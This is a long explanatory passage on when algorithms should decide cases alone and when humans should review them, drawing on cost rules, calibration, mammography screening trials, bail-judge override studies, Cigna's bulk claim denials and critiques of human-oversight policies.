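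Written rules can also contain mistakes. Jin, Wang and colleagues checked 833 rules at a large Chinese laboratory group and deleted 51 of them (*Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*, 2021). Most of the failures were human error, such as a misplaced capital letter that stopped a warning from appearing. The group now turns on automatic release for a test only after staff have issued a set number of reports, for example 3,000, without finding a fault in the rules. If they find one, the count goes back to zero. A run of 3,000 puts the upper bound on the error rate at 0.1 percent, provided that staff really read the reports. Jin and colleagues also say that doctors have made no complaints about 3.5 million automatic reports. This is weaker evidence, since a doctor who receives a wrong but plausible result has no reason to complain.

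### The cost rule

Laboratories set most of these limits by judgement. If a system can estimate its chance of error on each case, its owner can calculate which cases are worth a person's time.

Let p be the machine's chance of error on a case, r the reviewer's chance of error on the same case, E the cost of an error and c the cost of a review. Letting the machine decide costs p × E on average, while a review costs c + r × E. The machine should decide when

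p × E < c + r × E, which is the same as p < c/E + r.

Suppose an error costs $1,000, a review costs $20 and the reviewer is wrong 3 percent of the time. The cut-off is 5 percent, which is the review cost divided by the error cost (2 percent) plus the reviewer's error rate (3 percent). Reviewing a case costs $50 on average, including the cost of the reviewer's errors. Automating it costs $40 on average if the machine has a 4 percent chance of error, and $100 if the chance is 10 percent.

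| Cost of an error | Cut-off for the machine's chance of error |
|---|---|
| $100 | 23% |
| $1,000 | 5% |
| $10,000 | 3.2% |
| $100,000 | 3.02% |

As errors become more serious, the cost of a review matters less, and the machine error rate above which a case should go to a person approaches the reviewer's error rate. High stakes alone therefore don't justify a review. If the person is more likely than the machine to get the case wrong, a review adds cost and makes an error more likely.

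The 3 percent has to be the reviewers' error rate on the cases they would receive. If reviewers are wrong on 3 percent of all scans but 12 percent of blurred ones, the cut-off for blurred scans is 14 percent, and a machine with a 10 percent chance of error on a blurred scan should decide it without a reviewer. It is often better to take another scan, just as a laboratory asks for a new blood sample.

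C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for machines that read printed characters. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the version Chow published in 1970, in which passing a case on has a fixed cost, expressed as a fraction of the cost of an error. If that fraction is 0.2, the machine answers yes or no when the estimated probability of that answer is above 80 percent, and otherwise passes the case on. In the $1,000 example the fraction is 0.05, counting both the review and the reviewer's expected errors, so the probability must be at least 95 percent. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost of passing one on varies from case to case, as it does with the blurred scans.

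One kind of error often does more harm than the opposite kind. The invented lender loses $5,000 on a default and $500 on a good customer it turns away. Suppose a loan officer's review costs $20 and her mistakes cost another $130 per case on average, for a total of $150. Automatic approval is cheaper than review only if the chance of default is below 3 percent, and automatic refusal is cheaper only if it is above 70 percent. The officer should review everyone in between. If the lender has too few officers to do that, they should start with applicants who have about a 9 percent chance of default, because approval and refusal have the same expected cost at that point and a review saves the most.

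This calculation must use the machine's error rate before anyone corrects its work. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026), a theoretical paper that tests its ideas mainly in simulations, uses the term "masking" for corrections hiding the machine's own error rate. In one example, the machine is right two thirds of the time and reviewers catch 70 percent of its errors, so 90 percent of the finished work is right. A manager who sees only the finished work may conclude that the machine no longer needs reviewers, but without them a third of the decisions would be wrong.

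### Estimating the chance of error

Chow's rule gives the best possible division of cases only if the machine's probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. Developers have several ways to make the probabilities more accurate or to do without exact ones.

#### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. When it states a 3 percent chance of error, it should be wrong in about 3 percent of cases. Testers check this by grouping cases with known answers by stated probability and counting the errors in each group. If 1,000 cases with a stated 3 percent include 80 errors, the real figure is about 8 percent, and at the costs above a person should take these cases. The organisation can replace the stated probability with the observed one without retraining the model.

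A calibrated model's predicted error rate matches the true rate on average across a group, but the true rate can vary widely within the group. Suppose the model assigns a 4 percent chance of error to each of 1,000 applicants. The true error rate is 2 percent for the 800 who have salaries and 12 percent for the 200 who are self-employed. The average is 4 percent, so the model is calibrated, yet the cost rule would let the machine decide for the self-employed, who should go to a person.

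The match also lasts only while new cases resemble the ones used to check it. EuroSCORE, for example, overestimated the risk of heart surgery by more and more over time.

#### Learning to defer

Calibrated confidence scores estimate how likely a model is to be right, but not how likely the reviewer is. In learning to defer, developers collect past cases with the machine's answer, a person's answer and the right answer. They then train the software to pass on a case when the person is more likely to be right, by enough to justify the review. The software may keep a hard case because people do even worse on it, and pass on an easier one that people almost never get wrong.

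With enough data, this method can approach the best division of work between one machine and one group of people. It sets no upper limit on the number of errors. It fails when the people change, for example because experienced staff leave or the remaining staff now see only difficult cases. The data are also expensive, since an organisation seldom pays a person to decide cases that a machine has already decided.

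Simpler systems choose cases using only the software's uncertainty. Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads* describes one that refers a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, to a radiologist when the software's confidence is too low. Researchers tested it on 1,193,197 past examinations. Such a test can show which scans the software would refer, but not how radiologists would perform after a year of reading only those scans.

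#### Conformal risk control

With conformal risk control, the organisation chooses the error rate it will tolerate and uses that to set a cut-off. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced the method, which works with any model, even a badly calibrated one.

Suppose an organisation wants automated mistakes in no more than 1 percent of its cases, and has 999 past cases with known answers that nobody used to train the model. It tries a range of cut-offs and counts, for each, the cases that the system would have decided alone and got wrong. It then picks the most lenient cut-off for which

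(mistakes + 1) / (999 + 1) ≤ 0.01.

This allows nine mistakes. The extra 1 on top counts the next case as a mistake, to make up for the limited number of past cases. With fewer than 99 past cases, even a perfect record fails the test, and the system has to send every case to a person.

The guarantee is that the next case has at most a 1 percent chance of ending in an automated mistake, averaged over all the sets of past cases the organisation might have drawn, so an organisation with an unlucky set can do worse. The 1 percent is a share of all cases, including those that go to a person. A system that decides only a fifth of the cases can therefore be wrong in 5 percent of its own decisions and still meet the target.

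The mathematics assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, which *MultiRisk* (2025) explains informally as every order of the cases being equally likely. Nothing then distinguishes the next case from the earlier ones. This assumption fails as soon as a lender enters a new market. *CARE* (2026) relies on the same assumption to limit false statements in AI summaries of medical documents.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives an upper bound on how much a cut-off's risk can rise when the population changes. If no event is more than 5 percentage points more likely in one population than in the other, a cut-off with a true risk of 1 percent in the old population has a risk of at most 6 percent in the new one. An organisation can use this bound if it knows how far the populations differ, but it seldom knows this about next year's applicants.

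### Why confidence can be high on unfamiliar cases

All of these methods can fail on a case unlike any in the data, and the model may still report high confidence. A classifier learns a boundary between two kinds of case, and many classifiers become more confident the farther a new case lies from that boundary, even where they have no data.

A credit model might multiply the odds of repayment by 1.35 for every extra $10,000 of income, which is reasonable for applicants who earn between $20,000 and $100,000. If someone who earns $60,000 accidentally types an extra zero, the model multiplies the odds by 1.35 another 54 times, making them about 11 million times higher. The predicted probability of repayment is then almost 100%, so the cost rule would send this application to a person last.

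Similarly, an image model that can output only "healthy" or "diseased" must divide its confidence between the two, even if the photograph shows something unrelated.

A crude range limit would catch the mistyped income, so fixed rules remain useful alongside learned ones. The rules first check whether the case belongs to the population on which the system was tested, and then the confidence cut-off applies. The retinopathy device, for example, rejects poor photographs before looking for disease. Developers can also train a separate detector for unusual cases, but they can test it only on the kinds they have thought of.

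Such limits can exclude many people. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10.4 percent of examinations in a Scottish study fell outside the software's permitted use, so the women concerned got none of the benefit that the study measured.

A cut-off can also go wrong because the equipment changes. In that study, the software's maker recommended recalibrating it before the start, but the hospital lacked the time and approvals, so it used thresholds from its older scans. The software then flagged 14.6 percent of scans, compared with 13.0 percent in the earlier data. The increase could have been due to chance or to a software update on the X-ray machines. Updating the AI has a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares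 two versions of Transpara, which scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5 percent. A clinic that sends only the top scores for extra attention would therefore treat some women differently after the update, even if its rule stayed the same.

### The Swedish mammography trial

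The largest randomised test of sorting cases in this way took place in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with the older version of Transpara. In the AI group, one radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read scans that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas.

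The table's workload and detection figures come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Its other figures come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
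| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. But the trial's main question was about interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. If fewer readings had caused radiologists to miss dangerous tumours, those tumours would have appeared as interval cancers.

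The AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, so the result narrowly passed. It rules out a large increase in missed cancers but doesn't establish a decrease.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while the number of interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the other cancers might have been discovered after more than two years, and some might never have harmed anyone. All of them count as successes in the sensitivity figure, so its rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent probably overstates the medical benefit.

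A radiologist still read every scan in this trial, even those with the lowest scores, and could call the woman back. The AI group averaged 1.15 readings per woman. The trial supports removing the second reader from most scans, but it did not test removing the first. Screening programs can save readings this way only if two radiologists normally read each scan. In the United States usually only one does, and AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins found no significant change in detection or callbacks when AI assisted that reader.

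### When only the software reads the scan

A Spanish trial of 31,301 women, published in March 2026, compared standard double reading with a procedure in which scans that Transpara rated low risk were classed as normal without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read the other scans with Transpara's help. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this cut the radiologists' work by 63.6 percent. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but the share of women called back rose from 4.8 to 5.5 percent. For every 10,000 women, that is about 10 more cancers detected and 70 more callbacks.

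A higher detection rate does not show that the unread scans were free of cancer, because radiologists had the software's help with the other scans and could have found more extra cancers there than the software cleared by mistake. Interval cancers would be a better guide, as they were in Sweden, but Allegretto gives no figures for them. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, describes the trial as ongoing, and the researchers called for more work on the legal and safety questions that unread scans raise.

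Other recent work either keeps a human reader or only simulates AI-only reading. The Scottish team simulated using AI as the second reader when it agreed with the first radiologist that a scan was normal, so one person would still have read every scan. One setting would have saved 37 percent of the readings and missed none of the 106 cancers that routine screening found, though the true miss rate could still be as high as 2.8 percent. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* includes a 2023 simulation in which software alone cleared about half of the scans. Researchers are also interested in this approach for chest X-rays, because only 1 to 20 percent of those taken for screening show any disease, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, and radiologists spend most of their time on normal images.

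Under the cost rule, a screening programme that wanted to stop reading these scans would first have to decide how much it would pay to find each cancer the software misses. Suppose 1 in 5,000 of the scans that the software clears contains a cancer that a radiologist would have found, and each reading costs $20. Reading all the cleared scans then costs $100,000 for each cancer found. At 1 in 1,000 it costs $20,000, which many health systems would pay. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 5,000, researchers would need radiologists to read about 15,000 cleared scans if they found no cancers, or about 24,000 if they found one.

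## What human reviewers catch and miss

Having radiologists read scans that software has cleared is worthwhile only if they notice the cancers it missed. Reviewers of any kind miss some of a machine's errors and overturn some of its correct decisions.

### When review adds errors

Let e be the share of cases the algorithm gets wrong. The reviewer corrects a share d of those errors and wrongly overturns a share f of the right decisions. After review, the error rate is

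e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part counts the errors the reviewer leaves in place, and the second counts those the reviewer introduces. Suppose d is 50 percent and f is 2 percent.

| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right decisions overturned per 1,000 cases | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 18 | 6.8% |
| 4% | 20 | 19 | 3.92% |
| 2% | 10 | 20 | 2.96% |

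The reviewer performs equally well in every row, but a more accurate machine leaves fewer errors to correct and more right decisions to overturn by mistake. The same review therefore cuts a 10 percent error rate to 6.8 percent but raises a 2 percent rate to 2.96 percent. Review reduces errors only if the machine's error rate, e, is above f / (d + f), which is about 3.8 percent here.

Organisations rarely know d or f, but the condition is the same as requiring that more than half of the reviewer's overrides be right. A second expert can test this by checking a sample of overrides, without looking at the far larger number of cases the reviewer left alone. The test assumes that all errors are equally serious. The invented lender loses ten times as much on a default as on a good customer it turns away, so it would still gain from a loan officer who was right about only one in ten of the approvals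 she reversed.

If a reviewer ignores the machine in a yes-or-no decision, the final error rate is the reviewer's own, however good the machine is. For the two together to make fewer errors than either would alone, the reviewer has to know which of the machine's decisions to doubt.

### People and machines together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper expressed the differences in standard deviations so that results measured on different scales could be combined. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval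 0.07 to 0.39).

In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Two tasks from one research project show how differently this can turn out:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% right | 73% right | 69% right |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% right | 73% right | 90% right |

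The AI was wrong in 27 percent of cases in both tasks. In the hotel review task, people's harmful overrides outnumbered their helpful ones by 4 in every 100 cases. In the bird task, people corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The pooled results fit this explanation. Where people alone were better than the AI, people and the AI together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, and where the AI alone was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

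This is awkward for human oversight, because organisations usually adopt an algorithm when they believe it is better than their staff.

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. Still, the pattern has appeared in two nearly separate sets of studies and with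 two generations of technology. In an exploratory analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when both made the whole decision.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) offers contrary evidence. People working alone answered 55.5 percent of questions correctly. With a language model's help, they improved even on questions the model could not solve by itself. People working with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, also did better than GPT-4o alone. But these participants were working out an answer with the model, which is a different job from approving or rejecting a finished decision.

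### Judges who override risk scores

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges in a large US city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. A simple points system rated each defendant's risk of a new arrest and of missing a court date, and it recommended jail for about 16 percent of defendants. Judges could override it for any reason, and they did so in 12 percent of the cases in which it recommended release and 54 percent of those in which it recommended jail.

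A judge might override the system because she wants to release more people in general, or because she disagrees with it about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how many of the 80 percent with the lowest scores would have missed court or faced a new arrest.

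Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody saw what they would have done if released. As in the New York bail study, chance largely determined which judge heard each case, which let the team estimate the missing outcomes by extrapolating from judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10 percent, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

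The stronger and weaker judges overrode the system about equally often and for apparently similar defendants. They had similar experience, although the stronger ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which police said someone else had committed a serious violent offence while free before trial. In a survey, the stronger judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

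Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify the good ones. This makes it hard for a court to let only the six good judges use their discretion and hold the others to the algorithm. The study's result also depends on the local law, which allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. In sentencing, where judges are allowed to consider other things, an override that raised reoffending would not necessarily be a mistake.

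### Radiologists with and without AI

Most bail judges decide from a written report before the hearing, so they have little information that the algorithm lacks. Radiologists usually have much more information about a patient than the software does. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked under four conditions in random order, seeing the image alone, with the AI's estimated probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The reference standard was the combined opinion of five specialists with at least ten years' experience.

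The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's. This improved diagnoses when the AI's prediction had very high confidence and made them worse when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI was not given, did improve diagnoses.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight relative to their own. This mistake alone would still have left them better off with the AI than without it. But they also treated the AI's opinion as separate evidence, even though it was based largely on the same X-ray they were looking at.

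Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a radiologist and an AI each estimate a 70 percent chance that a particular patient has it. If their estimates rest on unrelated evidence, the combined chance is 84 percent. If both rest on the same shadow in the same image, the chance is still about 70 percent. A radiologist who raises the estimate anyway is counting the shadow twice and becomes too confident, so the AI has made the diagnosis worse.

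Given these mistakes, the team calculated that the best arrangement sends most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI. That supports dividing cases between radiologists and AI rather than having radiologists review the AI's output, at least until they learn to combine its evidence with their own. If they did this correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI. The AI in the experiment was an image classifier first described in 2019. A newer one would probably be more accurate, which would strengthen the case for letting it decide alone, but it might also produce explanations that change how people use it.

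### Too much trust and too little

Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias. People may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite contrary evidence. Both lower d, the share of errors that reviewers correct. Undue distrust of the machine raises f, the share of right decisions that they overturn. The cases of the bail judges and the radiologists suggest that distrusting the machine can do as much damage as deferring to it.

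Reviewers nonetheless often defer to algorithms. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggested ratings. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites research on London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system. They judged the matches correct about three times as often as they actually were correct.

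Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. As with the police in Durham, that agreement alone doesn't prove that officers deferred to the system.

In an online experiment, Sele and Chugunova (2024, *Putting a Human in the Loop*) found that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its recommendations, but their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate. About two thirds of participants chose the algorithm's recommendations over equally accurate ones from a person when they had to accept them unchanged. Letting participants adjust the recommendations raised that share by 7 percentage points. Participants were also less likely to step in when a recommendation was especially bad. An organisation could mistake the greater willingness to use such a system for evidence that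 oversight works.

### What oversight takes for granted

Experiments usually give reviewers time, a clear task and permission to disagree, which they often lack in real workplaces. The EDPS describes twelve common assumptions about human oversight that can fail in practice. The table shows five of them, with the cases the EDPS uses.

| Assumption | A case in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Reviewers can override the system | Polish job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. Advisers had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. |
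| Reviewers want to protect the people affected | Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated demands to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. Targets rewarded staff for the number of notices, and many passed them without proper review. |
| Reviewers are ready to act | In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television programme. |
| Explanations expose errors | In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate. |
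| Reviewers can make up for a poor system | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended some unsafe cancer treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it. |

The Uber case illustrates a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the same operator to check the machine's work. The operator also has little to do until something goes wrong, and then has to understand an unusual situation within seconds.

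Research that the EDPS adopts says an effective reviewer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, the freedom to disagree, and the intention to reduce harm. The need for this intention is easy to overlook. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

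### Cigna's bulk denials

Many US states require a health insurer's doctors to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how doctors at the insurer Cigna did this for certain tests and treatments. Software called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list that Cigna accepted for that procedure. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took about 10 seconds.

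Internal records showed that doctors issued more than 300,000 such denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of the denials after a $350 blood test found that he had a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although finding one would have required a test. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

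Cigna called the report inaccurate and misleading. It said PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks, and never prevents treatment, because the patient has already had it. Doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected diagnosis code, and those in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a refused service. Cigna also said its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but it did not say how long those reviews take.

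Cigna says the process only matches codes and involves no algorithm or AI. In its later answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whatever the label, software applied a written rule, and if the reporting is right, the doctor's signature almost never changed the result. In the model, d and f are then both close to zero, so the error rate after review is about the same as the software's own.

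Nobody has published that error rate. Matching codes may be right most of the time, and van Terheyden's case alone cannot show otherwise. Appeals reveal little, because Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal. A letter from a US House committee cited a rate of about 80 percent for overturned denials, but ProPublica reports that this figure covers requests for approval before treatment, which go through a different process.

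In the lawsuit, Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions because they used the system. The health plan required a medical director to decide, and Courthouse News reports that the judge rejected Cigna's reading of it, which would have let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge dismissed some claims but allowed part of the case to continue, without settling what the doctors had done. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that they were still gathering evidence in August 2026, by which time Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages.

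### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that many oversight rules invite arrangements like Cigna's. Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, but an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Another 14 stress that staff may use their discretion, though staff who have it often override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green finds little evidence that the usual components of such involvement, such as explanations and warnings against over-reliance, help people catch errors.

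His second objection is that oversight makes bad systems look safe. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than its staff, and then answer complaints about the algorithm's errors by pointing to the staff who check it. The agency can also blame those staff when something goes wrong.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and if the score may change sentences, the court needed to ask whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so.

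Green proposes two stages of "institutional oversight" rather than removing the reviewers and letting the algorithms run. In the first stage, an agency must explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, an algorithm's suitability depends on how trustworthy it is and how much individual discretion the decision needs. He accepts that a trustworthy algorithm can decide mostly or entirely alone when the decision needs little discretion. If the agency plans to have staff work with the algorithm, it must show by experiment that the combination works, first with lay people and then with the professionals who will use it. In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the plan. Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which the city council votes on surveillance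 technology after a public discussion.

The studies above strongly support Green's demand for evidence, but there are good replies to his pessimism about reviewers. Some reviewers do improve decisions, as the six or so judges did, and Green himself cites a child welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. An agency may also have to choose between staff with an algorithm and staff without one, because the law or public opinion rules out using the algorithm alone. On average, people with an algorithm do better than people without one.

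Average accuracy also hides rare breakdowns. Suppose a system normally errs in 2 percent of cases, but a broken data feed raises this to 40 percent for a day. The reviewer with a d of 50 percent and an f of 2 percent adds about 1 percentage point of errors on a normal day and removes about 19 on the bad one. Review reduces errors overall if at least roughly one day in 20 is bad. If breakdowns are rarer than that, automatic monitoring is a better way to catch them.

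The EDPS is more hopeful than Green. It agrees that adding a person guarantees nothing, but it treats human oversight as one safeguard among several and focuses on the conditions reviewers need. Green expects better conditions to help only somewhat. He adds that even perfect reviewers could not justify a system that is unjust when it works correctly. Evidence about reviewers cannot settle that objection, because it concerns which systems a government should have.

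Green's own proposal has drawbacks too. A small agency may not be able to afford two rounds of experiments. People may behave differently in an experiment than they do after a year in the job, so Green also wants agencies to keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm.

### What improves review

#### Judging first

Reviewers cannot simply copy the machine's decision if they record their own before seeing it. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms, and the EDPS recommends it for tasks that are not urgent. It does not correct the other mistakes people make. In part of the radiology experiment, participants read each X-ray first without the AI and then with it, and Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that this order affected the quality of diagnosis.

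The main drawback of having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer is the extra labour. If a full decision takes five minutes and checking the machine's answer takes one, judging first requires five times as many staff and removes most of the reason for automating. An organisation could instead have reviewers judge first in a random 5 percent of cases. Their independent answers would also show how often reviewers agree with the machine only because they have seen its output.

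#### Planted errors

Airport security uses threat image projection, in which software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns at once whether they caught it. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests similar tests for other reviewers, because people become less watchful when real errors are rare. Someone who reviews 100 decisions a day from a system with an error rate of 0.1 percent sees a real error about once every two working weeks. One planted error a day would take up only 1 percent of that person's time.

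Planted errors also measure d directly. If a reviewer catches 30 out of 50, d is probably between 46 and 72 percent. This estimate will be too high if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones. The EDPS gives no figures for how much planting errors improves detection. The organisation must also make sure that no planted case takes effect, since a fake refusal would harm any applicant who received it.

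#### Time and information

Time pressure makes automation bias worse, according to aviation research that the EDPS cites. In early 2022, Cigna's targets gave its doctors four minutes to decide whether to approve a treatment in advance, according to a ProPublica investigation republished by PNHP, a US doctors' group. Some of the doctors complained that this was too little time to do the job well. Even at four minutes each, the 300,000 PxDx denials would have taken 20,000 hours instead of 100, and about 60 doctors would have had to work on them full time for those two months.

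Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, involving a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests cost no more than that, so Cigna had previously just paid for them. Paying was sensible under the cost rule for choosing which cases to review. Denial became profitable when Cigna removed the time that review takes.

More time helps little if the reviewer has the same data as the machine. The clearest improvement in the radiology experiment came from the clinical history, which legal and practical obstacles had kept out of the AI's training data. Extra facts can also mislead reviewers, as out-of-state addresses did in the bail cases. An organisation should check which extra facts predict the outcome and train reviewers to concentrate on those. If it can record such a fact reliably, it can also give that fact to the machine, and the reviewer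 then loses the advantage.

Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the studies in the first meta-analysis and finds tentative evidence that people working with AI did better when they received feedback on the right answers. With this feedback, explanations from the AI were associated with the pair outperforming whichever of the two did better alone, and without it, with the pair doing worse. These comparisons are between studies, so something other than feedback could explain the differences. Feedback can also be slow to arrive, and a judge who jails a defendant cannot find out what that person would have done if released.

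#### Authority and second opinions

Reviewers need permission to disagree with the algorithm, including protection from managers who count overrides against them. The risk of blame also affects their decisions. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail cases in which only some judges' decisions came with a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common, perhaps because a judge who follows the algorithm has an excuse if the defendant reoffends.

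Authority to override, by itself, raises f as well as d. The bail judges were free to override, and most of them made things worse. Some agencies therefore require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override. The EDPS recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions, and the results depend heavily on the rule for combining the two opinions. The table uses the same reviewers as before (d of 50 percent, f of 2 percent) and assumes their mistakes are independent.

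| Machine's error rate | One reviewer | Either of two can overturn | Both must agree to overturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| 2% | 2.96% | 4.4% | 1.5% |

If the machine is accurate, review becomes useful instead of harmful when two reviewers must agree to overturn a decision. This adds little work, because the second reviewer needs to see only the cases that the first wants to overturn, about 30 in every 1,000. The benefit will be smaller in practice, because people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. To keep the second opinion independent, the organisation can mix these cases with others and hide what the first reviewer decided.

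### Losing the skill to review

All of these measures assume that reviewers can still do the task themselves. That ability depends on practice, which automation takes away. The EDPS partly attributes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 to pilots who relied on automated systems and had too little training to fly the aircraft by hand when those systems failed.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

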